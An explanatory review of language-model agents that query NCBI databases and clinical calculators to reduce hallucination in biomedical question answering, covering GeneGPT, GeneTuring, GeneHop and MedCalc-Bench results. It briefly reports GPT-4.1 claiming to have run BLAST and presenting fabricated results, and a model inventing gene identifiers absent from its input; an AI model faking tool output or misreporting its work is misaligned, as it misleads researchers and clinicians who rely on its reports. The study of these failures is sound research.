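# Language-model agents that use external tools and APIs to reduce hallucination in biomedical question answering

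## Why language models invent biomedical facts, and what a tool call changes

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a vast amount of writing, and whatever it can state from that training alone is its model memory. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. These models often answer questions about genes, drugs and diseases correctly, but they also hallucinate, meaning they give confident answers that are false or unsupported. A wrong chromosome or a made-up catalogue number reads as fluently as a correct one, so a reader who does not already know the answer cannot tell them apart.

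Since 2023, researchers have tried to reduce these errors by connecting models to external tools, such as the gene, variant and disease databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), or the formulas doctors use to estimate a patient's risk. The model looks the fact up, or has a program calculate it, and writes its answer from the result. How much this helps depends on the kind of question.

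### Three kinds of question

Many biomedical questions are about topics that thousands of authors have covered, such as the ultrasound signs of Down syndrome. Models can often answer these from memory, but they still make mistakes. In *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, GPT-5.1, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 all missed a question on the diagnostic criteria for celiac disease and another on the genes behind pancreatic cancer.

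Other questions can be answered from a single database entry. *GeneGPT* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the first system to connect a model to NCBI's databases. It calls such tasks data-intensive, because a model working from memory would have to store the entries precisely and recite them. Still other questions require calculation. A patient's kidney function is estimated by applying a formula to that patient's data, so no text contains the answer. Finding where a stretch of DNA sits in the human genome also requires computation, because a program has to compare it with about three billion letters.

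Most of the database questions in this field come down to a few sorts of record, and Jin and colleagues reprint real examples:

- **Gene symbols and aliases.** A gene has one official symbol and often several older names. The official symbol PSMB10 also goes by LMP10 and MECL1. Databases add codes of their own: in Ensembl, a European genome database, the gene FASTKD5 is ENSG00000215251.
- **SNPs.** A single-nucleotide polymorphism is a one-letter variation in DNA. At the SNP rs1217074595, on chromosome 20, a few people carry an A where nearly everyone has a G. NCBI's record links it to the gene LINC01270 and gives its frequency in one large collection of genomes as about seven in a million.
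- **Disease records.** OMIM (Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man) is a catalogue of genetic diseases and the genes behind them. For Meesmann corneal dystrophy, an eye disease, it leads to the genes KRT12 and KRT3.
- **Alignment.** To align a DNA sequence is to find where it fits in a genome. BLAST, NCBI's tool for this, matched one 128-letter sequence to chromosome 15 with every letter the same.
- **Reference genomes.** Positions only make sense against an agreed standard sequence, and the standard changes. The SNP above sits at position 50,298,395 in one version of the human reference genome and at 48,914,932 in the version before it.

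### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical account of why models invent facts. It starts with arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn spelling from regularities across millions of documents, but it cannot work out a person's birthday from their name. Similarly, nothing in an SNP's identifier number, such as 1217074595, indicates that the SNP is on chromosome 20. A model can memorise such a fact if the training text repeats it often enough. If the text states it once or never, the model learns little more than the form of a plausible answer.

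For a base model, which has learned from text but has had no further tuning, they prove a lower bound. In their idealised setting it holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that answer a question found nowhere else in the training data, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the text, and ordinary training tends to make it small. The third term is close to zero when N is large. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound is higher when there are more possible wrong answers. The value of 2/m is about 0.09 when the answer is one of 24 human chromosomes, and close to zero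 when it is one of some 20,000 gene symbols.

An earlier paper on the same theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), found no such statistical reason for errors on facts that the training text repeats, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic. Models can still get these wrong for other reasons. When asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, though there is only one. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model being poorly suited to the task, partly because it receives words in chunks of several letters. A later DeepSeek model that reasons step by step spelled the word out and counted correctly.

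Developers tune the base model further, often to make it more truthful, but most of their tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, where the model says it cannot answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.05, while abstaining scores zero. Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined work like this. The researchers propose stating a penalty for mistakes in the question itself. If a mistake loses t/(1−t) points, answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. For example, a mistake loses nine points when t = 0.9.

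Tests of biomedical identifiers fit the theory well. In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) asked GPT-4 for the codes of 18,800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of clinical signs in which ataxia, for example, has the code HP:0001251. Without any lookup, GPT-4 gave the right code for 8% of the terms, but it turned protein names into gene symbols with 95% accuracy. The terms appear an average of about 22,000 times each in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, while their codes appear about once. Gene symbols appear an average of 11,366 times, and the researchers suggest that they have become something like ordinary words.

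Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, found the same with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which got 8.8% and 9.3% of the codes right. Curators had never used about 40% of the terms to describe a disease, and the success rate on those terms was 0.3%.

Newer models are better, but unevenly so. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on human genes from memory, and scores were much higher for well-studied genes than for obscure ones. When asked which chromosome a gene is on, GPT-5 scored 53.5 out of 100 and GPT-4o, the best of the group, scored 56.2. *PRAXIS* (2026) reports better results. Claude Opus 4.7, writing structured case files without tools, made no identifier errors in the samples on proteins, CRISPR gene editing and large-scale "omics" data, but it did worse on chemical identifiers.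 However, each error-free sample had only ten cases, and a model that writes its own cases may stick to molecules it knows.

Hallucination rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and use the common distinction between intrinsic ones, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports an example of the intrinsic kind. The prompt contained a table of genes to rank, and across repeated runs Claude returned 20 identifiers per run that looked like proper gene identifiers but were not in the table. ChatGPT and Gemini returned none.

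Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, count an answer as a hallucination if the model understood the question and still scored zero. Huang and colleagues count any substantive option the model picks when the database has no answer on record. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, ask about terms that do not exist, such as "Convulorrhea", and count any response except an abstention as a hallucination. Across six open models, the rate was 16.2% when they asked whether a term existed and 33.4% when they asked what it meant.

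### The first GeneTuring set

Researchers have tested many of the tool-using systems on the 600 questions that Hou and Ji (2023) wrote for *GeneTuring tests GPT models in genomics*. The questions cover 12 tasks, with 50 questions each, in four categories: nomenclature, genomic location, functional analysis and sequence alignment. Hou and Ji scored 10,800 answers from six models by hand.

The questions came almost directly from databases, according to Shang and colleagues, who later enlarged the set. For SNP questions, they picked SNPs at random from NCBI's files, put each number into a fixed sentence, and used the chromosome listed in the file as the correct answer. For gene aliases, they drew human genes that had at least one alias and asked for the official symbol. Disease questions came from OMIM. For alignment, they chose a random chromosome, a random starting point and a length of 100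 to 150 letters, and copied out the DNA. Random selection makes this a hard test of memory, because most entries in a big database are obscure and so the questions are mostly ones where the theory predicts guessing.

Jin and colleagues reported how earlier models had scored without tools on the nine tasks that relate to NCBI's resources. Scores run from 0 to 1. The models included GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which were general models from OpenAI, and BioMedLM, a smaller model trained on biomedical literature.

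| Task | Sample item | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | BioMedLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official symbol for an alias | SNAT6 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Symbol for an Ensembl code | ENSG00000215251 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gene linked to an SNP | rs996319727 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chromosome of a gene | FOXL2NB | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Chromosome of an SNP | rs427884 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Genes linked to a disease | Bile acid malabsorption | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
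| Does the gene code for a protein? | ATP5F1EP2 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| DNA to human genome | A DNA sequence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| DNA to species | A DNA sequence | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | | **0.16** | **0.12** | **0.08** |

Even these averages are inflated by one task, which asks whether a gene codes for a protein. It is a yes-or-no question, so a coin toss would score about 0.5. Without that task, GPT-3's average drops to 0.09 and ChatGPT's to 0.07. A random pick among 24 chromosomes would score about 0.04, which is roughly what the models scored on SNPs. The models did respectably from memory only on disease genes, and Jin and colleagues suspect this is because the training text contained more about what genes do. GPT-3 also did well at picking gene names out of a sentence, according to a review on HackerNoon, but in that task the question already contains the answer.

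BioMedLM's low score is surprising, since biomedical training seems like the obvious remedy. BioGPT, also trained on biomedical papers, scored even lower, at 0.04. Both models were small and used the 2019 GPT-2 architecture, which partly explains their scores. Shang and colleagues found that both failed to understand many of the questions.

That cannot be the whole reason, because later and larger specialised models have the same trouble. In tests by Huang and colleagues, MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Google's general model Gemma 3 27B, did slightly better than Gemma on chromosome location (18 against 15) and clearly worse on naming a gene's type (53 against 64). They explain that papers and clinical notes contain little of what the databases hold. An article about a gene discusses its role in a disease but rarely gives its Ensembl code, and most SNPs never get an article of their own.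 Training on more biomedical text therefore gives the models more of what they already knew fairly well. It also doesn't seem to teach them when to abstain. Jung and Gonen report that specialised models often answered questions about non-existent terms more readily than smaller general ones did.

### What a tool call changes

Kalai and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. It could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else, but it would answer only a fixed list of questions. Tool use is an attempt to keep the reliability of the database while a language model handles the wording.

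Retrieval is the older and more general method. Software fetches text, such as web pages or article abstracts, and places it in the model's input before the model answers. This works if the answer is written somewhere a search engine can find it. For an exact record, querying the database through its application programming interface (API) is more direct. An API is a fixed format that one program uses to request data or a calculation from another. In a tool call, the model writes such a request, and software executes it and inserts the result into the model's text.

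Suppose a user asks which gene the SNP rs1217074595 lies in. The model receives the question and a description of the available tools. It first writes a request for the summary of record 1217074595 in NCBI's SNP database. Software outside the model pauses the writing, sends the request, and adds the reply to the model's input. The reply has dozens of fields, one of which lists the gene as LINC01270. The model then resumes writing and answers LINC01270.

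Answering a question often takes more than one call. A user who asks for the official symbol of LMP10 gives a name, but the database files its records by number. The model has to search for the name first and then fetch the records the search returns, which in this case are the human gene PSMB10, its mouse counterpart, and an old human record that NCBI has since replaced. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop like this, choosing a call, reading the result, and deciding whether to make another call or answer.

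With a tool call, the model no longer has to recall arbitrary facts. It can look up a very rare variant as easily as a well-known one, and when curators correct a record, the next answer can reflect the correction. The model still has to choose the right database, copy the number correctly and read the right field, and it can get any of these wrong. But these steps follow rules that a model can learn from a few examples, whereas such examples can't teach it the chromosome of an SNP it has never seen.

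A tool call helps only if it actually runs, and a model can also write text that imitates a tool's output. According to *Genolator enables protein function interpretation using a multimodal large language model*, GPT-4.1 may claim to have used BLAST on a sequence and present fabricated results. These look like evidence to the user, even though no program has compared the sequence with anything.

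## GeneGPT, 2023: teaching a model to query the NCBI databases

GeneGPT is a prompt and a short program that together let an existing language model query NCBI's databases. Jin and colleagues at the US National Library of Medicine, which runs NCBI, released the first version of their paper on 19 April 2023, and the journal *Bioinformatics* published it in 2024. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, and left it unchanged. They put instructions and solved examples in its input, a technique called in-context learning. OpenAI later withdrew Codex, so other groups have had to rebuild the system around newer models.

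A model that writes without interruption can make up a BLAST result, as GPT-4.1 sometimes does. GeneGPT makes this less likely by pausing Codex after each request and inserting NCBI's actual response.

### How the two NCBI interfaces work

GeneGPT uses two web APIs. E-utilities gives access to Entrez, NCBI's search system, which covers 38 databases. A program uses it by opening a web address, much as a browser does. The address contains the name of a function and a list of settings, and NCBI's server replies with text that a program can process. GeneGPT needs three of the functions:

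- esearch takes a search term and returns the numbers of the matching records.
- efetch takes record numbers and returns the full records.
- esummary takes record numbers and returns shorter summaries.

The `db` setting selects the database, `term` holds the search words, and `id` holds record numbers. `retmax` limits the number of results, and `retmode` sets their format, which in GeneGPT is usually JSON, a common text format for structured data.

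A lookup by name therefore normally takes an esearch call followed by an efetch or esummary call. Names alone are unreliable because one gene's official symbol may also be an old alias of another gene. NCBI's *Gene Help* (2005) describes the record numbers as unique identifiers that NCBI uses throughout its databases and tracks when it updates its annotations.

BLAST works differently because a search takes time. The program first sends a request containing `CMD=Put`, the DNA sequence, the database to search and the search method. The server replies with a request ID. To collect the result, the program sends a second request with `CMD=Get` and that ID. For the example in GeneGPT's prompt, BLAST searched a collection of 93 million sequences with a total of 1.1 trillion letters.

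Jin and colleagues chose web APIs partly because the user needs only an internet connection. NCBI stores the databases and does the heavy computing. The drawback is speed. In *GeneGenie*, Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues (2026) report that E-utilities limits users to three requests per second, or ten with an access key. They also ran BLAST on a local copy of the human genome. A search took one to three seconds, about 100 times faster than the remote service.

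### The prompt

GeneGPT's prompt has four parts. The first is an instruction: "Your task is to use NCBI APIs to answer genomic questions." The second is documentation for E-utilities and BLAST. The E-utilities passage gives a template for the web address, explains what each function takes and returns, recommends starting with esearch, and lists three databases: gene for genes, snp for SNPs and omim for genetic diseases. The BLAST passage gives a similar template and explains that Put comes before Get. The third part contains four demonstrations, which are GeneTuring questions with the whole solution written out. The last part is the new question, and it is the only part that changes.

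| Demonstration | Database | Calls | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official symbol for LMP10 | gene | esearch, then efetch | PSMB10 |
| Gene linked to the SNP rs1217074595 | snp | esummary | LINC01270 |
| Genes related to Meesmann corneal dystrophy | omim | esearch, then esummary | KRT12, KRT3 |
| Position of a 128-letter DNA sequence | nt (DNA sequences) | BLAST Put, then Get | chr15:91950805-91950932 |

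All four demonstrations use the same notation: the request in square brackets, an arrow (`->`), and NCBI's reply in another pair of square brackets. After the last call, "Answer:" introduces the result. Jin and colleagues wrote the demonstrations by hand, but the replies in them are what NCBI's servers returned, including all the clutter.

Codex has to infer a lot from these examples. The SNP demonstration skips esearch, because an SNP's number is already its record number, and drops the "rs" prefix. In the disease demonstration, the OMIM search returns five records: two forms of Meesmann corneal dystrophy, a different corneal dystrophy, and two keratin genes. The answer includes only the two genes, and the prompt doesn't explain why.

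### The loop

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. After each token, GeneGPT's program checks whether Codex has just written the arrow or a blank line. In plain pseudocode, the procedure is:

```
text = instruction + documentation + demonstrations + question

repeat:
    token = the next token Codex writes, given text
    add token to text

    if token is the arrow "->":
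        address = the last web address in text
        reply   = what NCBI returns when the program opens address
        add reply to text

    if token is a blank line:
        stop, and return whatever follows "Answer:"
```

Jin and colleagues ran Codex at a temperature of 0, which makes a model always choose the most probable token. Codex's training on code helped it write web addresses and interpret raw replies. It also accepted about 8,000 tokens of input, more than any other model available to the researchers. They needed the space because the demonstrations contain long replies and each new call adds another. *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Abedini, Shami and Silvello, 2026) reports that the original program cut text to stay within the limit and that these cuts could remove critical information.

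The task in the LMP10 demonstration is to find the official gene symbol of LMP10. Codex produces text in the same form for a new question, so the demonstration can serve as an example of a run.

1. Codex writes an esearch request with the settings `db=gene`, `retmax=5`, `retmode=json`, `sort=relevance` and `term=LMP10`, and then the arrow.
2. The program stops Codex and sends the request. NCBI's reply lists three record numbers, 5699, 8138 and 19171, and no gene names. The program adds the reply to the text.
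3. Codex resumes and writes an efetch request for all three numbers, again ending with the arrow.
4. The program sends this request too, and NCBI returns three records. Record 19171 comes first and is the mouse gene Psmb10, on mouse chromosome 8. Record 5699 is the human gene PSMB10, on chromosome 16, with LMP10 among its aliases. Record 8138 is an old human entry under the name MECL1, with a note that record 5699 has replaced it.
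5. Codex writes "Answer: PSMB10" and a blank line, and the program stops.

Codex has to pick the right gene from the last reply. The mouse gene comes first, and its symbol differs from the human one only in capitalization. The old human record, MECL1, also has LMP10 as an alias, so Codex could easily choose it by mistake. The question does not mention humans, so Codex has to assume that the user means the human gene.

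### Results on nine tasks

Jin and colleagues tested GeneGPT on the nine NCBI-related tasks in the 2023 GeneTuring set. They ran it with the full prompt and with a slim prompt that omits the documentation and keeps only two demonstrations, one on LMP10 and one on DNA alignment. The strongest competitor was the new Bing, Microsoft's chat-based search engine of early 2023, which retrieves information from the web. An asterisk marks the tasks for which the prompt contained a solved example.

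| Task | New Bing | GeneGPT, full prompt | GeneGPT, slim prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official symbol for an alias | 0.66 | 0.80* | 0.84* |
| Symbol for an Ensembl code | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gene linked to an SNP | 0.00 | 1.00* | 1.00 |
| Chromosome of a gene | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Chromosome of an SNP | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Genes linked to a disease | 0.84 | 0.76* | 0.66 |
| Does the gene code for a protein? | 0.97 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
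| DNA to human genome | 0.00 | 0.44* | 0.44* |
| DNA to species | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| **Average** | **0.44** | **0.80** | **0.83** |

Almost all of GeneGPT's lead comes from the four tasks on SNPs and DNA sequences. The new Bing averaged close to zero on those tasks, while the slim version of GeneGPT averaged 0.83. Search engines do not index most SNP records, and a random stretch of DNA is too specific to appear on a web page. On the other five tasks, the new Bing averaged 0.79, the same as GeneGPT with the full prompt and slightly less than the slim version's 0.83. The new Bing did best on disease genes, where it beat both versions of GeneGPT. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the many web pages about what genes do.

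The solved examples in the prompt do not explain GeneGPT's result. Excluding the two tasks demonstrated in the slim prompt raises GeneGPT's average to 0.88, compared with 0.47 for the new Bing. The demonstration questions seem to have stayed in the test, since GeneTuring has exactly 50 questions per task and the scores are multiples of 1/50, but each question can add at most 0.02 to a task's score.

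The scoring also differed, mostly in ways that worked against GeneGPT. Hou and Ji had graded the new Bing by hand and may have accepted answers that were nearly right. Jin and colleagues graded GeneGPT automatically and required exact matches on most tasks. For disease genes they measured recall, the share of the correct genes that the answer includes. An answer that names one of two correct genes scores 0.5, and adding a false gene does not lower the score, so some hallucinations can go undetected.

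It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the tools, because the new Bing and GeneGPT ran on different models and Jin and colleagues did not report a score for Codex answering from memory. GPT-3 averaged 0.16 without tools. Better memory seems unlikely to explain a jump from near zero to 1.00 on randomly chosen SNPs, but the comparison is much less conclusive for gene names and diseases.

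Abedini and colleagues list two versions of GeneGPT that are not in the 2023 preprint. "Turbo" replaces Codex with GPT-3.5-turbo-16k, a chat model that accepts more text, and averages 0.78 on the same nine tasks. "Lang" uses a method called ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, and averages 0.54. The same approach can evidently give quite different results depending on the model and the program around it.

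### Which parts of the prompt mattered

Jin and colleagues based the slim prompt on two sets of tests of the full prompt, which has six removable components: two passages of documentation and four demonstrations. They first removed one component at a time and measured how much GeneGPT's performance dropped. Then they tested each component alone.

Removing a component usually lowered performance on only one related task, because the other components contained much of the same information. Performance on the alignment tasks fell when the researchers removed the BLAST demonstration, but not when they removed the BLAST documentation.

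In tests of single components, GeneGPT failed on every task when given either passage of documentation alone. With only the LMP10 demonstration, it did about as well as with the full prompt on everything except alignment. With only the BLAST demonstration, it did well on the two alignment tasks, so the two demonstrations together covered all nine tasks. The published code has a switch for each component, so a user can repeat these comparisons by typing a six-digit code, such as 111111 for the full prompt or 001001 for the slim one.

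Jin and colleagues conclude that demonstrations are more useful than documentation. That is true of this prompt, but the test put documentation at a disadvantage. GeneGPT's program sends a request only when Codex writes the arrow, and it looks for the answer after the word "Answer:". Only the demonstrations show these conventions, so a model with only the documentation could have written a perfect web address and still received no reply. Chen, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2025) point out in *Beyond GeneGPT* that the documentation also omits `sort=relevance`, a setting used in the demonstrations that puts the best matches at the top of the list. Documentation that included these details might have produced better results.

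The slim prompt scored 0.03 higher overall than the full one. The difference comes from the yes-or-no task on protein-coding genes, where the slim prompt scored 1.00 and the full prompt 0.76. Both average 0.81 on the other eight tasks, so the overall difference does not mean that extra examples do harm.

The slim prompt's success on SNP questions is more surprising. The prompt's two demonstrations use the gene database and BLAST, and don't mention the snp database or the esummary function. Yet Codex wrote esummary requests to the snp database and answered nearly every SNP question correctly. Codex had probably learned about E-utilities in training, since programmers have used the service for many years and code that calls it is common. So GeneGPT still depends on the model's memory, but for the fixed format of a request rather than for individual facts.

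Codex had not memorized everything about the databases, though. The slim prompt doesn't mention OMIM either, and without an OMIM example, GeneGPT's score on disease genes fell from 0.76 with the full prompt to 0.66.

### GeneHop: questions that need several lookups

Each GeneTuring question asks for one fact, so Jin and colleagues wrote GeneHop to test whether GeneGPT could link several lookups. GeneHop has three tasks of 50 questions each. They built the questions from the SNPs, diseases and genes in GeneTuring and took the correct answers from NCBI's gene pages. Depending on the task, the model must describe what the gene linked to an SNP does, give the chromosome locations of the genes behind a disease, or list all the names of the gene that contains a given stretch of DNA.

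The researchers ended each question with "Let's decompose the question to sub-questions and solve them step by step." This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. None of the demonstrations showed Codex how to split up a question.

One question was where the genes related to cleft palate with ankyloglossia, or tongue-tie, are located. Codex worked through three sub-questions. The first was the disease's OMIM number, and an esearch call led to record 303400. The second was which genes are related to the disease, and Codex took the name CPX from a summary of that record. The third was where CPX is. Codex searched the gene database, received 20 record numbers, requested summaries of all 20, and correctly answered Xq21.1, a band on the X chromosome. The chain has four calls, while no demonstration has more than two.

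Codex also found a shortcut by itself when answering a question about the function of the gene linked to the SNP rs1241371358. The SNP record gave both the gene's name, LRRC23, and its record number, so Codex used the number directly and skipped the search that the documentation recommends.

| GeneHop task | New Bing | GeneGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Function of the gene linked to an SNP | 0.00 | 0.55 |
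| Locations of the genes linked to a disease | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Names of the gene that contains a DNA sequence | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| **Average** | **0.24** | **0.50** |

The new Bing again did slightly better on diseases. It mostly didn't need to chain lookups, because it found web pages that gave both the disease and the location. It was also graded more leniently on this task. Its answer of 17q21 would be accepted when the correct location was 17q21.2, whereas GeneGPT had to match exactly.

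The new Bing's zero for SNP functions is also misleading because GeneHop gives an abstention the same zero as an invented function, the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The new Bing answered all 50 questions by apologising that it could not find any information about the gene, so it made no false statements about genes. GeneGPT was more useful on these questions, but we cannot tell from the scores which system hallucinated less.

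The scores in the table above come from the May 2023 preprint. Later papers report a higher GeneHop score for GeneGPT. Chen and colleagues list 0.61, 0.67 and 0.35 for the three tasks in their tables, an average of 0.543, and credit these figures to Jin and colleagues, but their text gives the average as 0.50. Some of their GeneTuring figures for GeneGPT also differ from the preprint's, such as 0.70 instead of 0.66 for disease genes with the slim prompt. The differing figures may come from another version of the paper or from a rescoring of GeneGPT's published answers. The 0.54 that Abedini and colleagues report for the "lang" version is an average for GeneTuring, not GeneHop.

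### Where GeneGPT went wrong

Jin and colleagues read every error and sorted them by cause. The GeneTuring error counts match the scores of the slim version. The table omits three tasks because GeneGPT made no errors on them. Answers that earned partial credit count as errors here.

| Task | Wrong API or none | Wrong settings | Misread reply | Answer not in reply | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
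| Official symbol for an alias | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Chromosome of a gene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Chromosome of an SNP | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Genes linked to a disease | 15 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| DNA sequence to human genome | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 42 |
| DNA sequence to species | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| GeneHop: function of an SNP's gene | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GeneHop: locations of disease genes | 4 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
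| GeneHop: names from a DNA sequence | 0 | 30 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **19** | **38** | **48** | **32** | **49** |

All 19 errors in which Codex called the wrong API, or none, were on questions about diseases. Asked about an immunodeficiency caused by a defect in the MAPBP-interacting protein, Codex searched the gene database when it should have searched OMIM. Its request copied the LMP10 demonstration, including the limit of five results. Such errors are to be expected because the prompt has an example for genes but none for diseases.

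Some errors came from wrong settings in the API calls. In the one SNP error, Codex entered the record number as rs397784008, but the API required 397784008. The full prompt has a demonstration that drops the "rs", and GeneGPT made no errors on this task with that prompt. Wrong settings were far more common in long chains of calls. They caused 30 of the 38 errors on the GeneHop task that starts from a DNA sequence, where Codex has to use BLAST and then E-utilities.

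**Misread reply.** Here NCBI returned the answer, but Codex failed to extract it properly. The largest group was 29 answers about gene function, many of them incomplete but not false. One described SEPTIN11 as a "filament-forming cytoskeletal GTPase", a type of protein that helps give the cell its structure. That was correct, but NCBI's summary also mentions the gene's roles in cell division and transport within the cell, so the answer earned half a point. The task's score of 0.55 implies that about 13 of the 29 answers earned half a point.

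Nearly all errors in the "Other" category come from aligning DNA to the human genome. GeneGPT usually found the correct chromosome but gave a position that did not match the one on file, for which the researchers gave half a point. The score of 0.44 reflects 42 half points and one fully correct answer, which may have been to the question already solved in the prompt.

According to Chen and colleagues, the positions differ because GeneTuring's answers use hg38, one version of the human reference genome, while BLAST reports positions in whichever sequences match best. NCBI's DNA collection contains many human sequences, each with its own numbering. In GeneGPT's own demonstration, BLAST found a perfect match for the 128-letter sequence on chromosome 15, but the match ends near position 72.5 million in one sequence, 89.7 million in another and 85.6 million in a third. The demonstration's answer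 ends at 91,950,932, which is not in any of the matches printed there, so the example shows Codex a precise position that BLAST did not supply. GeneGPT's answers were mostly fine for a user who needs only the chromosome, but the exact positions were not safe to use.

In 32 cases, Codex made the right API call but the response did not contain the answer. Seventeen of these were questions about which chromosome a gene is on, and they were the only errors on that task. For example, Codex correctly searched the gene database for AC093802.1, but NCBI returned no records because the database has no entry for that name.

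Jin and colleagues class these questions as unanswerable with the API. GeneTuring has a correct chromosome for each of them, so the gap is in the database that GeneGPT searched, and a system with access to other databases might be able to fill it. A system limited to NCBI should abstain when a search returns nothing. But all four examples in GeneGPT's prompt end with a definite answer, and none shows a failed search. The error counts also do not separate cases where Codex reported finding nothing from those where it named a chromosome anyway.

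## Clinical calculators as tools, 2024 to 2026

GeneGPT looks up stored facts, but a patient's risk of stroke has to be calculated. Doctors do this with clinical calculators, which are published formulas and scoring rules, often filling them in by hand on websites such as MDCalc. Several research groups have given language models calculators as tools. Software does the arithmetic exactly, but the model still has to read the patient's note and supply the right numbers.

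### One calculation, step by step

Suppose a doctor wants to know how well a patient's kidneys work before choosing the dose of a drug. The patient is a 70-year-old woman who weighs 132 pounds. Her blood contains 1.4 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the calculator. Several formulas estimate kidney function, and the Cockcroft-Gault equation is a common choice for drug doses.
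2. Extract the values from the note. This equation needs the patient's age, sex, weight and creatinine.
3. Convert the units. The equation takes weight in kilograms, and 132 pounds is 60 kg.
4. Compute the result.

The Cockcroft-Gault equation estimates creatinine clearance, the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), times 0.85 for women

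For this patient, that is 70 × 60 / (72 × 1.4) × 0.85 = 35.4 mL/min.

A calculator tool makes only the final calculation exact. If the model enters this patient's weight of 132 pounds as 132 kilograms, the tool returns a creatinine clearance of 77.9 mL/min. A simple range check would accept both numbers, because some people weigh 132 kg and 77.9 is an ordinary clearance. But the result is more than twice the correct value, and the doctor might choose too high a dose. Other unit errors are easier to notice. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and this patient's level would be about 124. If the model entered that as mg/dL, the tool would return 0.4 mL/min, which would mean that her kidneys had almost stopped working.

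A model can extract the wrong value even when that value does appear in the patient's note. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) describes a note about a 51-year-old man whose creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at a clinic visit and 2.0 mg/dL in the emergency department six days later. The question required the emergency value, which gives a creatinine clearance of 30.3 mL/min. GLM-4.7 used the clinic value, which doubles the result to 60.6 mL/min. It had found both visits in the note but treated the clinic visit as the patient's first admission.

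### MedCalc-Bench, 2024

Most published scores for clinical calculation come from MedCalc-Bench (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a set of 1,047 questions on 55 of MDCalc's popular calculators. Each question consists of a patient note and a request for a particular value. The request usually names the calculator, so the model does not have to choose one.

The researchers started with more than 180,000 public patient notes, most of them from published case reports. GPT-3.5 picked out notes that suited each calculator, GPT-4 extracted the values, and medical professionals checked and corrected them. This produced usable notes for 34 calculators. The researchers generated notes from templates for ten others, and clinicians wrote the notes for the remaining 11. The researchers then wrote a program for each calculator to compute the reference answers.

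Of the 55 calculators, 36 are equations like Cockcroft-Gault. The other 19 are scoring rules, such as the HEART score for chest pain, which adds points for age, ECG findings and other risk factors. Scores and dates must match the reference answer exactly. Other equation results may be up to 5% off, so if the reference answer is 35.4, anything from 33.6 to 37.2 is accepted.

The questions also contain conventions that affect the answer. For a patient of normal build, creatinine clearance is calculated with the lower of actual and ideal weight. If the woman in the example were 160 cm tall, her ideal weight by the usual formula would be about 52 kg, and the expected answer would be 30.9 mL/min rather than 35.4.

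GPT-4 did best of the eight models tested in 2024. It scored 20.8% when it had to answer immediately and 37.9% when it reasoned step by step. With a worked example for the same calculator in the prompt, it reached 50.9%. Specialised medical models did much worse, as they had on gene questions. Even with a worked example, MEDITRON 70B scored 26.3% and PMC-LLaMA 7.0%.

Khandekar and colleagues sorted each wrong answer by its first error. The percentages below are shares of all of GPT-4's answers, and the model reasoned step by step in both columns.

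| First error | No worked example | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or rule | 35% | 20% |
| Wrong value from the note | 19% | 13% |
| Wrong arithmetic | 8% | 16% |
| **All wrong answers** | **62%** | **49%** |

GPT-4 itself sorted the errors, and a manual check of 200 found it 89% accurate. Arithmetic errors doubled with the worked example, probably because more answers reached the arithmetic without an earlier mistake.

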